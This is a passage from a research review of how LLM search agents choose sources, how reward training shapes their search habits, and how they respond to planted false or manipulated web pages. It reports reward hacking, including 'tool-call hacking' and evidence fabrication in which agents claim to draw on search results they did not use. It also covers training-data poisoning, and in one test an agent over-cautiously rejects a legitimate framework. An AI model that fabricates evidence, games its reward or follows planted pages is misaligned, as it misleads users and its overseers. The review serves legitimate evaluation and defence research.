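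The models could see the web addresses when they read all ten pages, too, so they had the information they needed to discount the weak pages. They used that information much better when they first rated the sources in a separate step.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with real news outlets. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named outlet had given a particular figure and asked again. Each of the 132 outlets had a reliability score that combined several published ratings. How much a model changed its answer barely correlated with the outlet's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at giving reliable outlets more weight.

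When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each outlet before answering, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so they contained some information about reliability. But the models applied these ratings inconsistently. Even with this prompt, the correlation between their ratings and how far their answers moved was only 0.46.

Differences between the tasks may explain why these effects are weak while the ranking in *Whose Facts Win?* is clear. Schuster and colleagues made two sources contradict each other and compared broad types, such as a registry and a social media user. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave the model one claim at a time, always from a news outlet, to weigh against its own first answer. A model may distinguish governments from strangers quite well and still treat careful and careless newspapers much the same.

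### Do agents act on these leanings when they search?

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the domains deployed agents cite are more popular than those in their search results overall. This is consistent with a preference for well-known names, but the popular sites may also have had more useful pages.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations more carefully. They had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and research papers. Another model, which could not see the sources, recorded which of the user's requirements each result met. Song and colleagues then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated the order so that each result appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. For example, ten favoured Booking.com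 and six avoided Expedia.

Some of these preferences outweighed the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical agent chose the worse result 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. Favoured sites may have had other merits not covered by the requirements, so Song and colleagues also swapped the source labels while keeping the descriptions fixed. Every model selected the same item more often under a favoured label, although for a few models the effect on hotels was too small to be sure of.

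They also trained three models to choose between two products, using Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the better of two responses more likely and the worse one less likely. The better product always met the request more fully, but in one version of the training it was labeled as coming from a particular invented shop 80% of the time. When two products were equally good, the models chose that shop's product about half the time before training and 70–75% of the time afterwards. In another version, the shop had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, and the trained models chose its product 25–29% of the time.

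The same method weakened a preference that the models already had. They initially chose Amazon over three rival shops in 54–63% of equal pairs. Training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time reduced this to 50–52%. An existing preference can therefore fade even when neither source has an advantage in the training data, provided that the model can see something that predicts the reward better than the source does, such as whether a product meets the request. For a factual question, the agent would need comparable evidence on the page about which answer is true.

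## How does training on answers change the way an agent uses sources?

Training on pairs of products can strengthen or weaken a model's preference for a shop, but a search agent may also learn to search less, to use one tool for everything, or to run searches and then answer from memory. The best evidence on this comes from studies that follow an agent through training or compare agents trained in different ways. If the compared agents started from different base models or learned from different questions, the reward may not explain why they behave differently.

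### Learning whether a search pays

In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model several times on the same questions and the same copy of Wikipedia, changing only the search engine. One engine returned random passages, one (BM25) matched keywords, and two versions of a third (E5) matched passages by meaning.

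With random passages, the agent soon stopped searching. With BM25, it searched more often as training went on, because it needed several attempts to find anything useful. With E5, it settled on a moderate number of searches. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 0.241 with random passages, 0.352 with BM25 and 0.430 with the better version of E5.

An outcome reward can therefore teach an agent how far to rely on a search engine, and here the agent learned a sensible level of reliance each time. But the agent could also earn rewards by answering from memory, so it learned how useful the engine was compared with its memory. The agent that received random passages, none of them useful, still correctly answered 49% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA. How much an agent learns to search therefore depends partly on how many of the training answers it already knows. *Retrieval, Reward, and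 Training Protocols* (2026) adds that if the training collection lacks the documents a question needs, the model can still earn the reward by guessing from memory, and training then reinforces the guess.

### Learning to distrust search

An agent can also search, find nothing useful and answer from memory while appearing to use the results. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Search-R1 was asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed in 1803. The search returned three documents that covered the price, the date and the ratification but didn't name the place. The model still wrote that it knew from the search results that the signing took place in Paris. Paris is correct, so this rollout gets full marks under an outcome reward.

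They call this evidence fabrication, and measured it by asking another language model whether the agent's reasoning or answer depended on the information it was given. Of 200 verdicts checked by hand, 197 matched the human judgment. They retrained Search-R1 on the same 3-billion-parameter base model and the same questions as their own agent, and it fabricated evidence in 16.08% of cases. The rate was 24.14% when the answer was wrong and 7.57% when it was right.

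Their own method, SOAR, makes the agent declare its source. For every query, the software fetches passages and separately asks the model what it remembers, without showing it the reasoning so far. The agent sees both results, labelled "external" and "internal", and before answering it has to state which one it is using. Its reward is

R = R_ans + 0.2·R_fmt + 0.1·R_mat

where R_ans is 1 for an exact match with the answer key, R_fmt is 1 if the format is valid, and R_mat is 1 if the answer matches the source the agent declared. An agent that remembers Paris can earn all three parts by declaring "internal". The extra reward is for labelling the source correctly, and it doesn't favour one source over the other.

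The fabrication rate fell to 6.75% with the labelled layout alone and to 4.05% when the declaration reward was added. Part of this fall may come from how fabrication is counted, because SOAR writes the model's memories into the same block of information that the judge checks. A remembered fact can therefore count as grounded in SOAR when it would count as fabricated in Search-R1.

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of bad training evidence. They picked questions on obscure subjects that the model could answer from memory, and replaced the correct passages with misleading ones. The altered samples made up only 5% of the training samples, but Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.08% to 18.23%. The rate rose from 13.19% to 14.98% for IKEA, an agent designed to balance memory and search, and from 4.05% to 4.38% for SOAR. Search-R1's average accuracy fell from 0.415 to 0.376, although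 the accuracy figures appear to come from the 7-billion-parameter models and the fabrication rates from the smaller ones.

On the corrupted questions, the agent was right to ignore the search results, because its answer earned full reward if it relied on memory and none if it believed the passage. But it seems to have learned to ignore search results on other questions too. If nothing visible set the misleading passages apart, the agent could learn to distrust search in general but not those passages in particular.

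What the model learns also depends on whether it already knows the answers to the training questions. If it had not known them, rollouts that relied on memory would have failed along with those that relied on the passage, and their equal rewards would have provided no training signal. For a small model with a fixed collection of documents, memory is often the only other way to the right answer, so the model learns to distrust search on questions it can already answer.

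A rise of two percentage points is small, and another training run might give a different figure. Still, the result is consistent with the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which training with planted false answers barely changed how often models repeated such answers.

### Learning to use one tool for everything

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma and colleagues studied how an agent chooses among four retrieval tools, which is closer to choosing between sources. The local collection is specialized and usually has less irrelevant material than the web, while the knowledge graph returns short summaries of facts from Wikidata and Wikipedia.

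Tool-call hacking is a kind of reward hacking in which an agent earns a high reward by making well-formed tool calls and giving correct answers, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. Such an agent may fall back on a narrow or repetitive pattern of calls, or its reasoning and answer may stay the same when someone changes the content of the tool results.

To track the first sign, they calculated the normalised entropy of the agent's tool use at each training step:

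H = −Σ p_i·log p_i / log K

Here p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. If an agent uses four tools equally, each p_i is 0.25 and H is 1. If it uses only one, H is 0. With shares of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, the sum in natural logarithms is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.105 + 0.078 = 0.428. Dividing by log 4 (1.386) gives an H of about 0.31.

DeepResearcher's entropy fell during training. Ma and colleagues retrained this agent with the larger set of tools and the usual rewards for format and correct answers, and called the result DeepResearcher+. In their tests, 94.6% of its tool calls went to web search and 3.2% to the page browser. It therefore worked mainly from the snippets in search results, which rarely show who wrote a page or what evidence the page gives.

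They suggest that training reinforces a tool that happens to bring rewards early and gradually suppresses the others, because the reward doesn't reflect what those tools contribute to individual steps. This fits the formula for the push between two sources, since that push is weak for any option the agent rarely tries.

Low entropy is not enough to show hacking, however, because a well-trained agent should use web search most of the time if it really is the best tool for most of the questions. The extra tools did not help accuracy much overall. DeepResearcher+ did worse than the original DeepResearcher on five of the seven question sets and better on two. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, an LLM judge accepted 64.3% of the original's answers and 61.7% of those from DeepResearcher+. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar set, it accepted 66.6% and 67.4%. Each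 of these scores comes from 512 questions and has a standard error of about two percentage points, so neither difference means much by itself.

A test with a tool that was deliberately useless for the task provides better evidence. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, adding this tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8. The agent that Ma and colleagues trained with their own method fell only from 45.6 to 43.9. An agent that chose tools by what they returned should have learned to stop using the useless one after a call or two.

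They also looked for the second sign by replacing a tool's results with the single word "content". In their example, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check, while their own agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. DeepResearcher's response illustrates how an agent can call a tool without using what it returns.

The tools an agent uses are only a rough guide to the sources it reads. Web search may return a health agency and a supplement shop in the same list, while the knowledge graph and the page browser may lead to the same statement on Wikipedia. An agent could use fewer tools while reading more publishers, or use all four and read only Wikipedia. The entropy curve therefore shows that training narrowed the agent's tool use, but not whether it made the agent prefer better or worse publishers.

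### What Proof-of-Use rewards instead

*Proof-of-Use* gives each retrieved item an ID number. After every tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, which items it is using. Three rewards depend on these statements.

The citation reward gives a step +1 if its statement has a valid format, a "yes" comes with at least one item number, a "no" comes with none, and the numbers exist. Otherwise the step gets −1. The final reward is the average of these scores over the rollout, or 0 if the agent answers without using any tool.

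The evidence-swapping reward tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the text. When the agent answers "yes", the software replaces the cited text with something unrelated and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7. When the agent answers "no", the software replaces one result with text another model wrote to seem relevant, and the reward is the rise in the probability of "yes".

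An LLM judge sets the answer-support reward by rating how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. Early in training, this rating makes up most of the answer score. As the agent's accuracy improves, the weight shifts towards the answer's correctness. The total reward is the average of the citation reward, the evidence-swapping reward and this combined answer score, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

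None of these rewards depends on whether the evidence is true. Ma and colleagues require the text that replaces a result after a "no" to be relevant to the question, but not to be factual, so the agent earns a reward for becoming more willing to call an invented passage helpful. This is a reasonable way to teach the agent to read what a tool returns, but it could also make the agent easier to mislead with a plausible false page.

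The Proof-of-Use agent also differs from DeepResearcher+ in more than its reward. Both had the same tools, but the Proof-of-Use agent first learned from GPT-5 demonstrations that Ma and colleagues had filtered for valid citations. Those demonstrations don't explain its whole lead, since a version trained only on them scored 45.5 on HotpotQA, compared with 67.2 after reinforcement learning. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from the new rewards and how much from a better starting point.

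### Does the agent reason from what it reads?

An agent may search sensibly and still not use the results. To measure this, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, defined three measures of faithfulness, each comparing one part of a rollout with the next. They applied these measures to the published versions of Search-R1 and ReSearch, another agent trained with an outcome reward. The table gives the scores on HotpotQA, out of a maximum of 1.

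| Measure | What it checks | Search-R1 | ReSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information–Think | The reasoning after a search uses the results and agrees with them | 0.564 | 0.586 |
| Think–Search | The query follows from the reasoning before it | 0.817 | 0.808 |
| Think–Answer | The last piece of reasoning contains the final answer | 0.774 | 0.912 |

Both agents usually searched for what their reasoning called for, but they used the results properly only a little more than half the time. It's unclear whether outcome training caused this problem, because there are no matching scores for the models before training. But agents can finish training with good accuracy and still often fail to use search results properly.

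Two other comparisons vary the reward while keeping the base model, training questions and search engine the same. In the first, the only change to Search-R1 was an added reward for correct formatting. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.431 to 0.436, but Information–Think faithfulness fell from 0.608 to 0.363 and Think–Answer faithfulness from 0.808 to 0.150. Xu and colleagues read some of the rollouts and found that the agent often went from one set of results to the next query without discussing the results. It also tended to keep searching until it ran out of searches and had to answer.

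In the second comparison, they added rewards for faithfulness, a method they call VERITAS:

R = R_EM + 0.05·R_info-think + 0.02·R_think-answer

R_EM is the usual exact-match score. The reward includes the other two terms only after the first pass through the training questions, because adding them from the start had slightly lowered accuracy. With the full reward, average Information–Think faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.693, Think–Answer faithfulness from 0.808 to 0.870 and accuracy from 0.431 to 0.445. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Information–Think faithfulness rose only from 0.349 to 0.356.

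The gain in Information–Think faithfulness should be read with some caution because the same 14-billion-parameter model supplied the reward during training and the scores afterwards. The agent could have learned to write what that model scores highly. The model's verdicts agreed with a human's on 46 of 50 examples, but those examples came from before the agent had any incentive to exploit the model. All three measures also depend on what the agent writes, which can omit passages it used or discuss passages that had no influence on its answer.

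Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, avoided part of this problem by measuring how the retrieved text affects the model's next words. They calculate

s = (1/m)·log [ P(a | h, E) / P(a | h, E hidden) ]

where a is the agent's next piece of reasoning and any query that follows, m is its length in tokens, h is everything before the search results, and E is the results. If the agent would have written the same thing anyway, s is close to 0. If the results made its words more likely, s is positive.

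They used s as a reward and compared three ways of training the same base model on the same questions. They also measured how often each agent used evidence that supported the answer and how often it used irrelevant evidence. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Supporting evidence used | Irrelevant evidence used | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
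| Effect of evidence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

With only the answer reward, the agent left most of the supporting evidence unused. But the table also shows that an agent rewarded only for responding to evidence responded to irrelevant evidence as well, and that adding the answer reward cut this from 28.9% to 9.1%. A reward for correct answers can therefore make an agent more selective, as long as something else makes it read the evidence.

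Guo and colleagues also tracked one rival method, IGPO, during training. IGPO rewards the final answer and any step that makes the reference answer more likely. As training went on, the agent relied mainly on memory in a growing share of rollouts, even among those with correct answers. Few studies show this change during training, but IGPO does not reward the final answer alone.

Agents trained only on answers can also fail to find the evidence. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang and colleagues (not the team behind SOAR) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 14,000 questions with and without extra credit for useful searches. The words of a query earned this credit when the query retrieved a passage known to support one step of the answer. On 1,200 new questions, the agent trained only on answers found an average of 27.5% of the supporting evidence, and it found none on 616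 of them. With the extra credit, the average rose to 32.0%. Average F1 on the main question sets also rose, from 51.3 to 54.3.

But when the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, neither consistently gave better answers. The extra credit seems to have improved searching more than reading. Jin and colleagues had earlier found no consistent benefit from rewarding retrieval, but they added the bonus to the score of the whole rollout rather than to the query that earned it.

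### Preference for what pays

These experiments mostly support the second of the three possible results of outcome training, in which the agent comes to prefer whatever earned rewards, reliable or not. The agent with a random search engine stopped searching, and Search-R1 fabricated more evidence after training on a few questions where memory worked better than the search results. DeepResearcher+ made nearly all its calls to one tool. Sometimes the option that earns rewards is also the more reliable one, as it was when the search engine returned random passages. But faithfulness can fall sharply while accuracy stays the same, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent has learned to use its sources well.

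This conclusion applies to the choice between memory and search, and more tentatively to the choice between tools. For the choice between publishers, the third result, in which the agent keeps its earlier preferences, is at least as likely. Most of these agents trained only on Wikipedia, so the reward could not favour a civil registry over a social media user or the reverse. This kind of training may still change earlier habits, since *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that Search-R1 gives way to repeated claims slightly more often than the model it was trained from.

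## Do trained search agents notice unreliable pages?

An agent that trains on a copy of Wikipedia rarely meets unreliable pages, but it will meet them on the open web. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for the kinds of queries users send, and classified 380 of them (4.3%) as content farms or similar low-credibility sites. They also asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 health questions with and without search. Searching changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unverified treatment.

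Real sites that look disreputable are often also wrong, so it is hard to tell whether an agent is reacting to a page's appearance or to its errors. Several experiments therefore use pages written specifically to vary accuracy separately from appearance.

### Pages that look disreputable but are right

*DeepStress* replaces the search engine with a language model that writes one page of about 100 words for each query. The experimenters control three properties of each page. "Trustworthiness" is how credible the page looks from its address, title and style, so it is closer to authority than to reliability. Relevance is whether the page deals with the query, and factuality is whether its claims are true. Pages meant to look untrustworthy have addresses from a published list of misleading and fake websites, and they read like clickbait. One, an accurate account of Debussy's orchestral music,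 begins "OMG you won't believe".

In one condition, every page was good in all three respects. In each of the other six, only 50% or 0% of pages were good in one respect, while all pages were good in the other two. Twelve systems each attempted 400 questions in all seven conditions, for a total of 33,600 runs. Half the questions came from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. The agents could search up to 100 times per question.

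The table shows how results for five of the systems changed when every page went from looking respectable to looking disreputable. All figures are percentages of runs. SpiqaDR is a 3-billion-parameter agent trained to search scientific papers. "Effort" is a setting that controls how long OpenAI's models reason.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Ran out of searches | No marked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
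| Search-R1 | 80.2 → 79.0 | 19.5 → 21.0 | 0.2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0 → 63.7 | 30.5 → 29.8 | 8.5 → 6.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| DR Tulu | 59.8 → 40.9 | 28.4 → 20.5 | 0 → 0.3 | 1.0 → 3.8 | 10.8 → 34.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0 → 62.0 | 15.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 22.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2 → 33.0 | 3.8 → 4.0 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 32.0 → 62.7 | 0 → 0 |

Search-R1 showed no sign of noticing unreliable pages. Its accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%, and a sample of its reasoning contained almost no doubts about page quality. When pages looked disreputable, the GPT-5 systems and DR Tulu more often named a particular source or website in their queries, apparently to find something better. DR Tulu's lower accuracy is harder to interpret. Most of the drop came from runs that ended without a properly marked answer. This could reflect caution, or the strange pages may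 have disrupted its output format.

But every disreputable page in this condition was relevant and, by design, true. Ignoring appearances did not hurt Search-R1, while GPT-5-mini at high effort gave about half as many correct answers as before and no fewer wrong ones. An agent that distrusts a clickbait site on the real web can look for a better source, but this condition had none. Further searching could not help, and GPT-5-mini at high effort ran out of searches in more than 60% of its runs. The condition can show whether agents respond to authority, but not whether responding makes their answers more reliable.

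### When the pages are false

Agents that ignore the quality of their evidence are misled by false pages. When every page was false, Search-R1 gave a wrong answer in 89.5% of runs and never abstained. GPT-5-mini at low effort was wrong in 26.0% of runs and abstained in 45.0%.

Part of this gap comes from model memory, because a model that can already answer a question from memory can detect a wrong answer on a page. Without a search tool, GPT-5-mini at low effort answered 61% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 32% for Search-R1. Memory gave almost no help on BrowseComp-Plus. Given only false pages, the twelve systems on average answered less than 1% of those questions correctly and 41% wrongly, and abstained on 34%.

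False pages were also harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR abstained in 38.0% of runs when every page was off topic, but in only 15.2% when the pages were on topic but false. DR Tulu's wrong answers rose from 33.8% with irrelevant pages to 59.1% with false ones. An agent answering a question about Debussy can reject a page about the siege of Sparta by its topic alone, but it needs prior knowledge or another source to detect that a page about Debussy is false.

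### Giving credit for declining to answer

*DeepStress* introduces a reliability-aware score that, unlike ordinary accuracy, can give an agent credit for abstaining. It first measures how good the available evidence was:

ρ = T × R × F

T, R and F are the shares of pages that look trustworthy, are relevant and are factual, respectively. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong or improperly marked answer scores 0. If the agent abstains or runs out of searches, it scores 1 − ρ.

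Suppose an agent reads four pages about Britney Spears's birthplace. All four are relevant and look trustworthy, but two name the wrong town, so ρ is 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The agent scores 1 for answering "McComb", 0 for answering "New Orleans" and 0.5 for declining. Answering scores better on average than declining only if the agent has more than a 50% chance of being right. Declining would have scored 0 if all four pages had named the right town, and 1, as much as the right answer, if all four had named the wrong one.

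Because T is part of ρ, the score oddly gives full credit to an agent that reads four accurate pages written in a clickbait style and refuses to use them. It also gives the same credit for deliberate abstention and aimless searching. Applied to the outcome counts for the runs in which every page was false, the formula gives GPT-5-mini at high effort about 0.92. Of that, 0.64 comes from running out of searches and only 0.04 from abstaining. Search-R1 gets about 0.11.

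The outcome counts are also more reliable than some of the published scores. GPT-5-mini at low effort has a reported score of 0.90, averaged over the three conditions in which one property is at 0%. But it answered incorrectly in 22% of those runs, so its score can't be higher than 0.78.

### Did narrow rewards make the agents brittle?

*DeepStress* concludes that "narrow RL-based rewards tend to produce brittle models" and attributes the GPT-5 systems' greater robustness to the scale and diversity of their training. The comparison can't establish this, because the GPT-5 models may differ from the openly available agents in almost every respect. The open agents have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and most build on Qwen2.5 models from 2024, while OpenAI has not published the size or training of the GPT-5 models. Not all the smaller agents had narrow rewards, either. SpiqaDR's reward multiplies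 scores for finding the right papers, for the answer and for the format, and DR Tulu was trained on rubrics.

For a more useful comparison, the experimenters ran the same test on Qwen2.5 models without search training. SpiqaDR started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so comparing those two models roughly shows what changed with training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is at least closely related to the model that Search-R1 started from. The last two columns average the three conditions in which one property was at 0%.

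| Model | Correct, all pages good | Correct, one property at 0% | Reliability-aware score, one property at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| SpiqaDR | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Search-R1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

SpiqaDR was no more brittle than its starting model. Search-R1 gave more correct answers than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model even with bad pages, but it got less credit for declining to answer (0.02 versus 0.13). This credit is the difference between the last two columns.

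Other evidence supports the narrower claim that rewarding only correct answers makes an agent less willing to decline. *EchoSpec* tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted, and reports that its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps of training on exact match. *BAPO* (2026) likewise concludes that training search agents only on correctness makes them less reliable. Both results are unsurprising because these rewards give no credit for abstaining.

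It is less clear that such training makes an agent fail to notice disreputable pages. The published results for the untrained models average the three properties together, so they don't show whether those models paid any more attention to appearances than Search-R1 did. Search-R1 may have inherited a tendency to accept retrieved text as true, then trained on a collection that did nothing to correct it.

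### A ready answer against scattered records

A page can also mislead an agent without looking suspicious. *DRNoise* (2026) tests agents on 100 invented research tasks, one of which asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No accurate document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out by combining a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records. A separate set of records leads to the same answer. The second version of each task keeps all the original records and adds one ordinary-looking page that directly states a wrong answer. For the supplier question, that page is a short review in a trade publication.

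| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 |

In most of the new errors, the model gave the false page's answer. Each model switched to that answer on between 73% and 98% of the tasks it had solved without the page. A different agent framework, MiroFlow, also failed badly with GPT-5.4, its score falling from 70% to 22%.

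With the false page present, GPT-5.4 still retrieved at least one honest record on every task, so the search engine did not cause its failures by leaving out accurate information. But GPT-5.4 searched an average of 4.5 times, down from 7.1 without the false page, and collected a complete set of records on 16 tasks, down from 45.

The false page has an advantage that has nothing to do with its credibility, because it answers the question in one step. To refute it, the agent has to keep going through several steps that each yield only part of an answer. *DRNoise* includes a simple model of this. Suppose a refutation takes m searches, and before each one the agent has a probability s of stopping and accepting the answer it has already seen. It then accepts the false answer with probability

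1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 0.2 and m is 4, this is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. An agent that continues four times out of five, and would draw the right conclusion from the full records, is still wrong more often than right. Allowing it more searches doesn't help, because it stops before it uses them. These values of s and m are illustrative, and the experiment did not measure them for real models.

Two further tests with GPT-5.4 support this explanation. In the single run used for comparison, it solved 12 of the 100 tasks with the false page present. When the experimenters replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, the model solved 63. When they skipped the search and gave the model all the records along with the false page, it solved 91. GPT-5.4 can therefore work out the true answer and prefer it to the false one, but it usually stops searching before it has found enough material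 to do so.

Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. On another supplier question, GPT-5.4 searched nine times, four more than it had needed without the false page, and still answered "Rook Machining". It had retrieved a record showing that one of Rook Machining's shipments was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06, as well as records identifying the right supplier, Palisade Coatings.

These are general-purpose models in a common framework, so the drops can't be attributed to any particular search training. Believing a page that answers the question is also sensible in ordinary life, where such pages are usually right. But outcome rewards probably strengthen this habit, because in most training collections some passage states the answer marked correct, and an agent that has found it gets no extra reward for checking. *EchoSpec* makes this argument about Search-R1, which searches less when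 several passages offer a ready answer, whether true or false.

### What makes a false page persuasive?

Zhu and colleagues tested long research reports instead of short answers. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, checked by hand that it was false, and had a language model write documents supporting it. After filtering, they had 5,933 misleading documents, which varied in style and in the standing of the institution named as the source. They tested two open frameworks for research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it only mentioned or rebutted it.

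A single misleading document raised the share of reports that reached the false conclusions from zero to 54.7%. Adding more made little difference, and the share peaked at 61.0% with three documents in total.

| What varied | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Standing of the institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
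| When the agent received the documents | Before research 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

The agents responded to how a source looked, and the style of a research paper was the strongest cue. Models also favour institutional sources when they choose between labelled passages without searching. Here that preference misled the agents, which believed a false document more often the more respectable it looked. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, distinguished much more sharply between institutions. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the source had high standing and in only 8% when it had low standing.

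Timing had a larger effect than any cue on the page. An agent that reads a false claim early may later find something that contradicts or displaces it, but an agent that reads the claim just before writing its report has little chance to check it. Averaged over the three models, WebThinker was misled less often than DeerFlow by documents it received at the start (27.7% against 53.3%), but slightly more often by documents it received just before writing (87.7% against 83.3%). Its advantage therefore seems to come from the research it does after reading the document rather than from better judgment of the document. By contrast, moving the documents up or down the list of search results changed the average rate by less than two percentage points.

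The supplier experiment gives similar results for source authority. When the false answer came from a trade review, GPT-5.4 switched to it on 84% of the tasks it had previously solved. Presenting it as an official audit report did not raise the rate (83%), but presenting it as a hedged, anonymous forum post lowered the rate to 54%. That is still very high, because an anonymous forum post that contradicts a company's delivery records should persuade hardly anyone.

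### Some models resist much better than others

Dong and colleagues compared 17 models from 2025 on 300 test cases. In each case, they added one unreliable page to real search results and checked whether the agent's answer reproduced the harm the page could cause. The cases covered misinformation, biased claims, advertising, harmful advice and hidden instructions to the agent. The table shows how often five of the models failed in three kinds of system. The simplest runs one search and gives the model the results. The second lets the model decide when to search, up to three times. The third, a deep research system, breaks up the question and reviews what it has found before answering.

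| Model | Results handed over | Model searches for itself | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | not tested |

These percentages are useful for comparing systems but not for estimating everyday risk, because Dong and colleagues kept only test cases that had already misled Qwen3-8B in a trial. All five models did better when they could search for themselves, presumably because they found other pages to compare with the bad one. Misinformation was on average the hardest category in all three kinds of system. GPT-5 repeated it in 35.6% of cases when it was given the search results, and in 8.3% when it could search for itself.

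More recent models show the same spread. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, with manipulated pages among the search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the product or service those pages promoted, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%.

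Manipulated pages almost never misled GPT-5.4-mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 adopted most of the false answers in the supplier tasks. The difference probably comes from the tasks. An unfamiliar brand has to compete with familiar products that appear in the other search results, and a page's promotional content is a good reason to doubt it. In the supplier tasks, the trade review promoted one invented company over another, and the only evidence against it was in records that GPT-5.4 often didn't finish collecting. A model's failure rate in one of these experiments is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

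An agent can also resist bad pages because it is suspicious in general, but then it may reject legitimate things too. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models about add-on skills for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real and legitimate agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases that contained no manipulated pages. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, by contrast, accepted invented skills in 17 of 18 cases. If a test counts only how often an agent falls for bad pages, an agent that rejects everything would get the best score.

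### Recognising a bad page without acting on it

Models can often identify a misleading page when asked to. Zhu and colleagues had five models with search tools check every document, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of these models then ran the research agents, which adopted the false conclusions in more than half of their reports. The filtering should have made the agents' task easier, because it removed any document that even one checker failed to judge misleading. But the checkers were explicitly told to verify a single document, whereas the agents were writing a report.

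Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini could pick out some unreliable pages when that was its only job, but usually followed such pages when answering a question. They call this a knowledge-action gap. Using the model to filter out suspicious results before the agent saw them cut the failure rate by roughly half in the two agents they tested. The filter caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages, and most of those it caught were not well disguised. A warning in the agent's prompt that some websites might be unreliable had little effect.

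More specific instructions work better. In the supplier tasks, telling GPT-5.4 to verify its answer against the evidence raised the number of tasks it solved from 12 to 28. Telling it that summaries may give wrong answers and to trust the underlying records over them raised the number to 67. But that instruction describes the exact trap the experimenters had set, and a user on the open web would not know which trap to describe. More checking also doesn't always improve the answer. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that cautionary prompts made ten shopping agents verify more, but agents that had already accepted a false claim rarely abandoned it.

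Zhu and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for verification throughout the research with a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without either defence, 60–76% of reports in DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The prompt reduced this to 37–57%, the checking agent to 20–58%, and the two together to 15–62%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models, the combination was worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the original agent, so it could retrieve the misleading documents again and treat them as confirmation of the false conclusion.

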